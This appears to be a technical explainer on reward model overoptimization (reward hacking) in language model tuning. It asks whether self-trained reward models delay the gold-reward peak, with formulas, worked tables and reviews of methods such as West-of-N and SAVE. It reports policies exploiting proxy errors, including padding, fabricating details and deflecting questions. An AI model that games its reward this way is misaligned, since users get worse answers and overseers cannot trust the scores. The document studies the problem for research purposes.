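# Do self-trained reward models delay overoptimization? The evidence from gold-reward experiments

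## How overoptimization is measured against a gold reward

To make a language model's responses more helpful, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which responses people like, and then tune the language model to score well under it. At first, the scores and the quality of the responses rise together. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the quality falls, a failure called reward model overoptimization. Developers can delay it by asking people to judge the tuned model's latest responses and retraining the reward model on those judgments. Because human judgments are slow and expensive, some researchers have let the models supply the new judgments themselves. Testing whether this also delays overoptimization requires measuring when the quality of the responses starts to fall.

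### Tuning from human feedback

Reward models are trained on human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded several pairwise comparisons. These judgments are noisy, as the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

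A reward model is a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into win probabilities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The formula gives a response that scores one point higher than the other a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher an 88% chance. For each labeled pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response people chose, so training raises that response's score relative to the other's. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a reward of 3 from another without first fixing a common zero.

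Researchers call the language model under tuning the policy, and they have two common ways of optimizing it against a reward model. Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone: draw N responses to a prompt, score them all, keep the top one. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

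r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the current policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current policy from π₀, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Before tuning, the KL is zero. At 4 nats, the policy's responses are about 55 times more likely, on geometric average, than they were before tuning. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

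A reward model is fit to a limited set of pairs, so its scores can become unreliable when a policy strays too far. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarizers against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with mild optimization but got worse as optimization increased, and at the far end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

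In the course slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, which looks similar. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the policy does get better at earning reward, but the reward no longer matches what people want.

Self-training is one proposed repair. A researcher trains a model on labeled examples, has it label some unlabeled ones, and trains again on the enlarged set. The labels the model produces are called pseudo-labels. For a reward model, the unlabeled examples are typically responses generated by the policy. The reward model scores two responses, labels the higher-scoring one "preferred", and the pair is added to the training data. In some versions the policy itself, or another model trained on the same labeled data, judges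 the pair instead, but no person looks at the new pairs. Ouyang and colleagues describe a more expensive alternative, in which people compare responses from the current best policy before the next reward model is trained. Self-training also differs from using simulated annotators, the prompted language models that stand in for human raters in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), because a simulated annotator adds judgments from outside the loop.

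### The synthetic setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Drawing the curve with human judges is expensive because each point needs a new batch of comparisons. Researchers already had partial substitutes. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, checked their best-of-N answers with a second reward model trained on a separate split of the data. Lambert describes a version in which Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter reward models, each on half of the preference data, then trained the policy against one and scored it with both. But two models of the same size, trained on judgments from the same pool of people, may well share mistakes, and the second will then miss the errors that the policy exploits.

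*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges entirely with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and defined true quality as that model's score. Later gold-reward experiments are based on this design.

A policy then generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred, without adding noise to the labels. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing.

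They trained the proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining 90,000 pairs. The training data showed which response had won each pair, but not the gold scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the proxies are smaller than the gold model because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and pairing a small proxy with a large gold model roughly reproduces that limitation.

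Gao and colleagues next optimized against each proxy using best-of-N and PPO. They used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments and set the KL penalty in PPO to zero. The gold model then scored the resulting responses. Gold scores played no part in the optimization, and because they require only computation, the researchers could take them at as many points along the way as they liked.

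An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the response with the highest proxy reward is "A sponge", which has a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 100, the top response is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Because scores on single questions vary this much, they average over many questions.

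They also reuse one large pool of M responses per prompt for every value of N, following a method from Nakano and colleagues. They sort the pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response in position i is the best of N random draws from the pool with probability C(i−1, N−1) / C(M, N), where C counts combinations. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for every N up to M.

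The best-of-N experiments ran to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL. The reinforcement learning experiments reached a higher KL, roughly ten times that of best-of-N by Lambert's estimate.

Coste and colleagues later rebuilt the gold-reward experiment from open models. Their gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They added a condition with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate human disagreement. Their best-of-N runs stop at N = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, because of the compute required. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, and each further nat would need about 2.7 times as many samples.

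*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a much stronger judge, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. The paper focused on how peak gold reward depends on the number of labels. Peak reward grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

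The gold reward also comes from a model, so it can differ from human judgment. In the riddle example, the response with the highest proxy reward at N = 30,000 is a sentence about potholes. Its gold reward of 0.55 is higher than that of the sponge answer, though most people would rank the two the other way. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup leaves out is the gap between labels and what people intend. They add that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate with one another. The setup does provide a fixed measure for comparing one reward model before and after retraining.

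### The shape of the curve

To draw gold reward against the amount of optimization, one needs a number for the amount. For best-of-N the standard choice is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If we rank all the responses the policy might give by proxy reward, each has a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/N.

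The argument assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close for long responses, which rarely repeat word for word. When two reward models pick from the same policy's samples, a researcher can compare them at equal N without knowing the exact KL.

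Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Aouad and colleagues give another reason for using the square root. They prove that if the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of that starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K) in average gold reward. The largest possible average gain therefore grows in proportion to d.

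For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with zero set at the initial policy's average gold reward and one unit equal to one standard deviation of gold reward. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy: its size, the data behind it, and so on. The first, α, is the slope at the start, the gain from each unit of d while the proxy is still a good guide. The second, β, is the strength of the bend. Gao and colleagues connect the two with different kinds of error. If a proxy equals gold reward plus random noise, some of the selection goes to waste on lucky noise, and gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never turns down. They put the downturn, and so most of β, down to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers always won in the training pairs, a proxy may go on adding reward for length well after length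 has stopped helping.

This curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the curve reaches its peak height of α²/(4β). A caption in the paper's appendix mislabels α/(2β), the location of the peak, as the maximum gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula before seeing any data beyond N = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. They could not fit the proxy scores well, although these rise roughly linearly with d.

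Reinforcement learning follows a different form:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The reinforcement learning formula has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height β·exp(α/β − 1). The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The exponential makes the peak's position sensitive to α/β. If α/β goes from 4 to 5, the peak's d is multiplied by 2.7 and its KL by 7.4, while the best-of-N peak moves only from d = 2 to d = 2.5. A small error in either coefficient can therefore cause a large error in a peak inferred from a curve fitted to the early part of a reinforcement learning run.

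Some reinforcement learning runs may have no clear peak in gold reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used three model families and two gold models and found that gold reward levelled off while proxy reward kept rising. The height of such a plateau can be measured, but its location depends on how one defines its start. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain did not reflect true quality. Under one proxy, the tuned policies invented details about nonexistent entities in 97% to 100% of probes, and under the other they deflected factual questions in 67% to 98%.

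KL is useful for comparing overoptimization only within one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize, so we can't judge which proxy is sounder from a peak at 4 nats for best-of-N and one at 40 nats for PPO. Within a method, the relation between KL and gold reward is fairly stable. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy, peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't change the relation and only stopped the policy sooner on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

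### When a peak has moved

If a reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or N of about 147.

In one outcome, α and β both rise by 20%, to 1.2 and 0.3. This raises every point on the curve by 20%, giving the peak a height of 1.2, but the peak stays at d = 2, so overoptimization is not delayed. In the other outcome, α stays at 1 and β falls to 0.2. This delays overoptimization by moving the peak to d = 2.5, or N of about 1,400, where its height is 1.25.

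| Gold reward at | N = 16 | N = 147 | N = 1,400 | N = 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 1, β = 0.25) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Both coefficients up 20% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| β alone cut to 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

At N = 16, a typical setting for a low-budget experiment, the reward model with both coefficients raised looks clearly best, even though its peak hasn't moved. The one with the lower β looks like a modest improvement. The two are tied at N = 147, and the difference that matters here appears only at larger N. A comparison at one fixed N can usefully show that a retrained reward model picks better responses, but not whether the peak has moved.

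Peak height also doesn't show where the peak is, since both retrained models beat the original on height. The ratio of α to β determines the location, both here and in the reinforcement learning formula. Self-training could in principle delay the peak by raising α or lowering β. Raising α alone to 1.2, for instance, would put the peak at d = 2.4, or N of about 860.

There is a practical snag, which is that the top of the curve is nearly flat. With d* for the peak's location and R* for its height, the best-of-N formula becomes

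R(d) = R*·(1 − ((d − d*)/d*)²)

Increasing d to 25% past the peak lowers gold reward by one sixteenth. For the original reward model, this means that a nearly tenfold increase in samples, from N = 147 to N = 1,400, lowers gold reward only from 1.00 to 0.94. Random variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small or produce one by chance. Showing that the peak has moved therefore requires repeated runs with different random seeds and an estimate of the uncertainty in the peak's location.

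To show a delay, a study has to report proxy and gold reward for the reward model before and after self-training, over a range of KL that includes the peak in gold reward. If gold reward is still rising at the highest KL measured for both models, the experiment ended too early to locate either peak. If it has started to fall for the original model but is still rising for the retrained one, that is evidence of a delay, though of unknown size. The proxy curve is necessary because gold reward may stop falling only because the optimizer has stalled, and a proxy reward that keeps rising rules that out.

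Gold reward has to be plotted against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, or against N for best-of-N. Training steps are not a suitable axis for reinforcement learning because a retrained reward model might only move the policy more slowly, so that gold reward peaks after more steps but at the same KL. The original and retrained reward models need to be tested with the same starting policy and optimizer. The gold model can't be used to produce pseudo-labels or to choose which retrained version to report. Otherwise, the proxy gains information from the gold model and is no longer purely self-trained.

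## Why training on its own labels might keep a reward model reliable for longer

Self-training gives a reward model new responses, but no new judgments from people or the gold model. The case for self-training starts with those responses.

Developers usually train the reward model once, on responses that the policy wrote before tuning. Tuning then changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score text of a kind it has rarely or never seen. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, argue that the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on such text and that the policy then exploits the difference between the learned reward and the true one. Their example of this drift is the average response length in AlpacaFarm, which went from 278 before tuning to 637 after PPO. The paper gives the first number in characters and the second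 in tokens, so the size of the change is unclear. To avoid collecting new human comparisons, their method, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), retrains the reward model on unlabeled samples from the tuned policy, then tunes a fresh copy of the original policy against the retrained model.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch in *West-of-N*, using a dataset of Reddit summaries. Their policy was orders of magnitude more likely to generate its own samples than the summaries in the human preference data. They suggest that adding more human pairs like the existing ones mostly improves the reward model on responses the policy seldom produces.

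Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, add that even policy samples stop being useful once the reward model has learned what it can from them. A policy that is still training keeps supplying new samples from the regions that optimization reaches most often. Wang, Wu and colleagues also object to using labels from a stronger outside model, because the reward model then can't become better than that model.

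Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn in gold reward to responses unlike the training data. If retraining adds such responses to the training data with correct labels, β in the best-of-N formula should fall and gold reward should peak later. The responses are easy to collect, but correct labels are hard to get because they come from the model whose errors they are supposed to correct.

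### How a student can beat its teacher

Researchers call the model that assigns the pseudo-labels the teacher and the model they train on those labels the student. The student may only copy the teacher's decisions. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) show in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* that copying can be an optimal solution. A classifier agrees with all of its own pseudo-labels, so a student can reach the lowest possible loss by keeping every decision and becoming more confident. The same can happen to a reward model. Multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on its own pseudo-labels but doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-N picks the same responses and the gold reward curve stays the same.

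So something has to stop the student from copying. One possibility is that correct labels spread to similar examples. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, analyzed a student that has to fit the pseudo-labels and also give the same answer to neighboring examples, such as slightly altered versions of one photo. If the teacher mislabels a photo but gets most of its neighbors right, the student can't fit the mistake and stay consistent, so it tends to drop the mistake. They proved that

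student error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × teacher error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ

Here c measures how well connected each class is. Any small set of examples from a class must have a neighborhood at least c times as large. The other constant, μ, limits the share of examples whose true label would change after a small alteration. The theorem assumes that c is above 3 and that the teacher is wrong on less than a third of the examples in each class. With c = 5 and μ near zero, the student makes at most half as many errors as its teacher.

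For a reward model, an example would be a pair of responses, its class would be which response people prefer, and its neighbors might be paraphrases. The teacher's errors would then have to be scattered among correct labels. Occasional slips would meet this condition, but errors from a bias toward padded answers would cluster together, because a paraphrase of a padded answer is usually padded too. Preference pairs may also have a larger μ than photos, because changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

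*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a related condition, that a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. Its example is a crude teacher that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learns nothing else. A student built on a language model's sentence representations is more accurate than the rule, and also does reasonably well on texts with neither word. Self-trained reward models are in a worse position than the second student because they are usually the same size as their teachers and can represent their teachers' mistakes.

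A common precaution is to keep only the confident labels. RLP, for example, samples ten responses to an instruction, groups them by meaning, and creates a preference pair only if the largest group contains a big enough share of the ten. The preferred response is the highest-scoring one in that group, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other groups. The labels therefore depend on how often the policy gives the same answer as well as on the reward model's scores. This helps if the policy's most common answer is usually the better one, which seems plausible for a factual question but much less so for a request to write a poem.

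Agreement can also stop being a good guide to correctness as training goes on. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments that treated the model's majority answer as correct. Performance improved, then collapsed, and label accuracy had been falling before the collapse. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable, but identifying them required the true answers. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in a music reward model first trained on pseudo-labels. Its loss stayed flat on held-out pseudo-labels but rose substantially on real preferences, because the model had become confidently wrong. Softening the pseudo-labels and training for less time helped.

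RLP has a second variant that needs no pseudo-labels. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two policy responses to the same instruction have in common, with the aim of discarding superficial detail. But a reward model has to tell such responses apart, and it's hard to see why the information they share would be the useful part.

Training a model on its own labels can also help by correcting random errors in the original labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier whose training labels are each wrong with the same probability p, independently of one another. The classifier is an average over the labeled examples, so many of the errors cancel. After training, it assigns the right label to many examples that came with the wrong one, so a second round of training on its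 own labels starts from cleaner data. In a toy problem, this raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were well separated, but brought no improvement when they were close together. The proof that retraining improves accuracy applies when p is close enough to one half and the training set is neither too small nor too large.

Human preference labels contain errors, but the errors are not equally likely for every pair. The gold-reward experiments allow a clearer prediction because the experimenters control the noise. Gao and colleagues added none to their gold labels, so averaging has no random errors to remove. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of theirs, which is much closer to the case that Das and colleagues analyzed. If self-training helped only with flipped labels, it would probably be because it corrected errors in the old data, not because it taught the reward model about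 new responses.

Das and colleagues got better results by retraining only on examples where the model's prediction matched the label it had received. This added 6.4 percentage points of accuracy for an image classifier with deliberately noisy labels. Policy samples have no label to compare against, so this check can't be used on them. The teacher's errors on policy samples also aren't random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out that a model that mislabels an input does so every time, so averaging over repeated copies doesn't remove the error.

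Pace and colleagues rely partly on a more accurate teacher. A reward model for reinforcement learning has to score each response separately, but a teacher can read two responses side by side and pick one. Such pairwise models can be more accurate, partly because their choices don't have to fit a single set of scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pairwise model can learn all three preferences, while any set of scores will get at least one wrong. On the Reddit data, the pairwise teacher had a held-out accuracy of 72.5%, against 70.9% for a scoring model trained on the same human labels, and the self-trained student reached 72.5%. The student can benefit in this way only if the teacher is also more accurate on policy samples and scores can reproduce most of its choices. The benefit ends once the student is as accurate as the teacher.

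All of these mechanisms depend on a teacher that is mostly right about the new responses, which suggests retraining before the policy has moved far. Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by training a classifier to identify gender in high school portraits taken over several decades. Trained on photos from 1905 to 1935, it scored 98% on other photos from those years and 75% on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training through the intermediate decades in order raised it to 84%. Errors can compound with each step, and Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) later proved a considerably better bound under weaker assumptions.

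Whether gradual self-training helps also depends on how the data changes. Portraits as a whole look slightly different from one year to the next. Kumar and colleagues also tried keeping the old photos and mixing in a growing share of new ones, and gradual self-training didn't help there. Best-of-N looks more like this second kind of change, because raising N makes rare, high-scoring responses more common without altering the responses themselves. A policy can therefore move in small steps of KL and still produce responses very different from those the reward model was trained on.

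### The West-of-N theorem

Pace and colleagues call their method West-of-N because it combines best-of-N with worst-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the teacher picks the best and the worst, and the student trains on that pair, with the best marked as preferred. This is meant to avoid pairs of similar quality, where a slightly inaccurate teacher will often prefer the worse response.

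Let T(a ≻ b) be the teacher's probability that response a beats response b, and P(a ≻ b) the true probability. The theorem assumes that the two differ by at most ε for every prompt and every pair. It concludes that, as N grows without limit,

P(best ≻ worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

The proof compares the chosen pair with any other pair, a and b:

P(best ≻ worst) ≥ T(best ≻ worst) − ε ≥ T(a ≻ b) − ε ≥ P(a ≻ b) − 2ε

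The first and last inequalities apply the assumption. The middle one holds because, with unlimited samples, the selected pair is the one for which the teacher's predicted preference is most certain. The result follows by taking a and b to be a pair whose true preference is certain, so that P(a ≻ b) = 1. If the teacher is never off by more than 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are right. At ε = 0.25 the guarantee falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

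The proof assumes, without saying so, that such a certain pair exists for every prompt. If the clearest preference available has probability q, the guarantee is only q − 2ε. When all the policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good, q is close to one half and the guarantee is too weak to be useful, however good the teacher is. In an example from Wang, Wu and colleagues, the policy was asked for the topic of a passage and answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, and the reward model gave them 7.469 and 7.719. A rule that always pairs the highest score with the lowest would train the reward model to widen that gap, which it could do only by learning something about the wording.

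The assumption about ε is a bigger problem because it must hold for every pair, and a held-out accuracy of 72.5% is only an average, which doesn't limit the worst case. Suppose the teacher assigns one bad response a 0.95 probability of beating almost any other, but people would choose it over the teacher's lowest-ranked response only 10% of the time. Then ε is at least 0.85, and the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the labels are right is −0.7 at best, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

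Such responses can matter even if they are rare. If the policy writes this one once in a thousand attempts, the chance that it appears in the pool is 0.2% for N = 2, 6% for N = 64, 63% for N = 1,000 and over 99% for N = 5,000. When it appears, the teacher will probably pick it as the best, and the student learns to score it even higher. The theorem requires a large N so that the teacher can find its most certain pair, but a larger pool is also more likely to include the responses that the teacher misjudges most.

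Even a correct label can harm the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' riddle example, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes highest among 100 responses. That sentence might well be better than the worst of the 100, in which case a pair labeled that way would be correct. Training on the pair would still raise the tornado sentence's score, without comparing it to the sponge answer it had displaced.

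Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large N could exploit the teacher in this way, but they report no sign of it up to N = 64. That is about 3.2 nats, a small amount of optimization compared with the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used. One of Pace and colleagues' optional filters keeps only the pairs about which the teacher is confident. It would leave the overrated response in, because the teacher is very confident about it. Another filter removes responses that the policy was unlikely to write. It is more likely to catch the overrated response, but it also keeps the training data closer to what the policy already does.

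### SAVE's minimax argument

Wang, Wu and colleagues make the search for mistakes central to their method, SAVE. The reward model also learns an anchor for each prompt, which estimates the average score of the policy's responses. Responses that score above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad, and the reward model trains on these labels while the policy trains on the reward.

They describe this as a minimax problem, in which one side tries to raise a quantity that the other tries to lower. The quantity is

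M = L − βK

where L is the reward model's loss on its self-assigned labels, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and β is the strength of the KL penalty (not the bend in the gold reward curve). Updating the reward model lowers L. The policy aims only for higher reward, but Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that this also raises M, because optimization leads to responses that the reward model gets wrong. The reward model would then always be practicing on its current weaknesses.

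Under their lemma, a small policy step toward higher reward raises M if three conditions hold. S is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward on the policy's own responses.

- C1: the step increases S.
- C2: the step raises L by at least some positive constant times the increase in S.
- C3: the increase in the KL penalty is smaller than that same constant times the increase in S.

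By C2, L rises by at least the constant times the increase in S, and by C3 the penalty subtracts less than that, so M rises. C1 isn't strictly needed for the inequality, but it supplies the interpretation that M rises because the reward model's errors are growing. C1 is also quite believable, since Gao and colleagues observed a widening gap between proxy and gold reward. Whether C3 holds depends on the strength of the penalty.

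The argument depends mostly on C2, which Wang, Wu and colleagues assume without deriving. L contains the reward model's scores and its anchor, but not the true reward. If two worlds had the same policy and reward model but different human preferences, L and every update to the reward model would be identical in both, even if the scores were accurate in one world and badly wrong in the other.

L can fall while the reward model's error rises. Suppose a prompt has its anchor at 0 and a single response above it, whose true reward is −1. If the reward model scores the response at 1, the squared error is 4, and the response's part of the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.31. If the policy then finds an equally bad response that scores 3, the squared error rises to 16, but this part of the loss falls to 0.05. It falls because any response above the anchor is treated as good, and more clearly so the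 higher it scores. L has another term, which keeps the anchor near the average score, and that term may rise enough to satisfy C2. But it would rise just as much if the second response's true reward were 3, and in SAVE it adjusts only the anchor, not the scores.

Self-assigned labels can reveal errors in which a reward model contradicts itself, for instance by scoring two paraphrases very differently, and training can then resolve the contradiction in favor of the more common judgment. SAVE's anchor avoids one such error in the cinematography example. The anchor is 5.375, which is below both scores, so both answers count as good and the model doesn't learn to separate them. But if the reward model overrates padding in every response, its labels are consistent and training doesn't correct the error. A person who read the padded answers, or the gold model, would supply the missing information.

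The earlier theorems on self-training don't establish whether the whole loop helps, because they mostly describe a teacher labeling examples that don't depend on its labels. In SAVE, the labels change the reward model, the reward model changes the policy, and the policy generates the next examples. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of language models that generate their own rewards, also distinguishes one-way pseudo-labeling from training in which the policy and reward evolve together. In such a loop, a kind of response can become more common in the training data because the reward model overrates it.

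## Why pseudo-labels might leave the gold peak where it was

Several papers each make part of the case against self-training. Retraining on pseudo-labels may spread out the reward model's scores without changing how it ranks responses, in which case the gold peak can't move. Even if the ranking does change, the pseudo-labels add no evidence about people's preferences beyond what the original labels contained. Some pseudo-labels will also be wrong, and training on them could make the peak come earlier.

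### Stretching the scores

No paper cited here contains the following derivation, but it needs only the Bradley–Terry loss and the definitions of the two optimization methods.

Suppose the reward model scores response a above response b by a margin Δ, and therefore labels a "preferred". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the loss on such a pair as

log(1 + e^(−Δ))

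Multiplying every score by a number c greater than 1 changes the margin to cΔ and the loss to log(1 + e^(−cΔ)), which is lower for every pair with a margin above zero. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 at c = 1, 0.13 at c = 2 and 0.05 at c = 3. Human labels limit this effect because some of them contradict the reward model's ranking. On those pairs the loss rises as the margin widens, so increasing c stops lowering the average loss once the model is about as confident as its accuracy justifies. The model's own pseudo-labels never contradict its ranking, so the loss on them keeps falling as c grows.

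Using the reward model's own probabilities as labels doesn't help. If the model estimates a 73% chance that people prefer response *a*, and that estimate becomes the pseudo-label, the loss is already at its minimum and training doesn't change the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, likewise warn that a reward model trained on all of its own pseudo-labels performs exactly as it did before.

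Stretching keeps the scores in the same order, so under best-of-N the gold peak doesn't move. The same is true of any change that preserves the order of scores within each prompt, even if the change differs between prompts, because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, points out the same property in its training objective.

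The proxy curve, however, becomes c times as steep, which widens the gap between proxy and gold reward even though the chosen responses are the same. Gao and colleagues corrected for such differences after their experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit a validation set, and they note that the rescaling does not affect best-of-N.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is less simple, because the size of the scores matters there. The policy maximizes its average reward, E[r], minus λ times its KL. With stretched scores, the objective becomes

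E[c·r] − λ·KL = c × (E[r] − (λ/c)·KL)

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by c is the same as dividing the penalty coefficient by c. The best policy gives each response the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(c·r(x, y)/λ)

in which only the ratio c/λ matters. As λ goes from very large to very small, the original and the stretched reward model lead to the same series of policies. They therefore produce the same curve of gold reward against KL, with the same peak.

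At any given λ, however, they stop at different points on that curve. Suppose the reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses to each prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best policy then has a KL of c²s²/(2λ²). With s = 1 and λ = 0.5, the original reward model (c = 1) takes the policy to 2 nats, and doubling the scores (c = 2) takes it to 8. If gold reward peaks at 4 nats, one policy stops short of the peak and the other goes well past it. With a stronger penalty, λ = 1, the two policies would stop at 0.5 and 2 nats. Both would stop short of the peak, and the stretched reward model would look better. An experiment that compares two reward models at a single penalty can therefore find a gain or a loss even when the models differ only in the size of their scores.

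Real training doesn't reach the best policy exactly. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling the reward to make little difference to their reinforcement learning runs, most of which had no KL penalty, because their optimizer adjusts for the scale of the loss. But *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* describes reinforcement learning algorithms as notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards.

The result for reinforcement learning also requires the stretch to be uniform. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best policy. Doubling the scores for only some prompts would shift more of the KL to those prompts, which could move the gold peak. A nonlinear change to the scores could also move it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a log-sigmoid function that gives a response little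 extra credit once it is much better than a reference response. This function preserves the rankings within each prompt but leads reinforcement learning to different policies.

Self-training usually does more than stretch the scores. A reward model uses the same weights for every response, so pushing two responses apart also shifts the scores of others, and filters change which pairs it learns from. But the derivation shows that, under best-of-N, the peak can come later only if the retrained reward model ranks some responses differently. At large N, only changes among the few top-ranked responses matter. Greater confidence or a lower loss on pseudo-labels is not evidence that those rankings have changed.

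### What the original labels can support

Training on pseudo-labels can change how a reward model ranks responses without improving the ranking. A better ranking requires new information about which responses people prefer, and pseudo-labels are derived only from information the reward model already had. Aouad and colleagues used a simplified model to work out how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can support.

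Their model has a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. The policy sees the results and picks a relevant response, but it has to stay within K nats, on average, of a starting policy that ignores the rewards. Its average gain over μ is then at most

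σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term is the limit σ√(2K), which applies to any policy, however good its information. The M term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about a response the annotator never compared, so picking one brings no gain on average. The most the policy can do is pick the best of the relevant responses that the annotator did compare, and the highest of m draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

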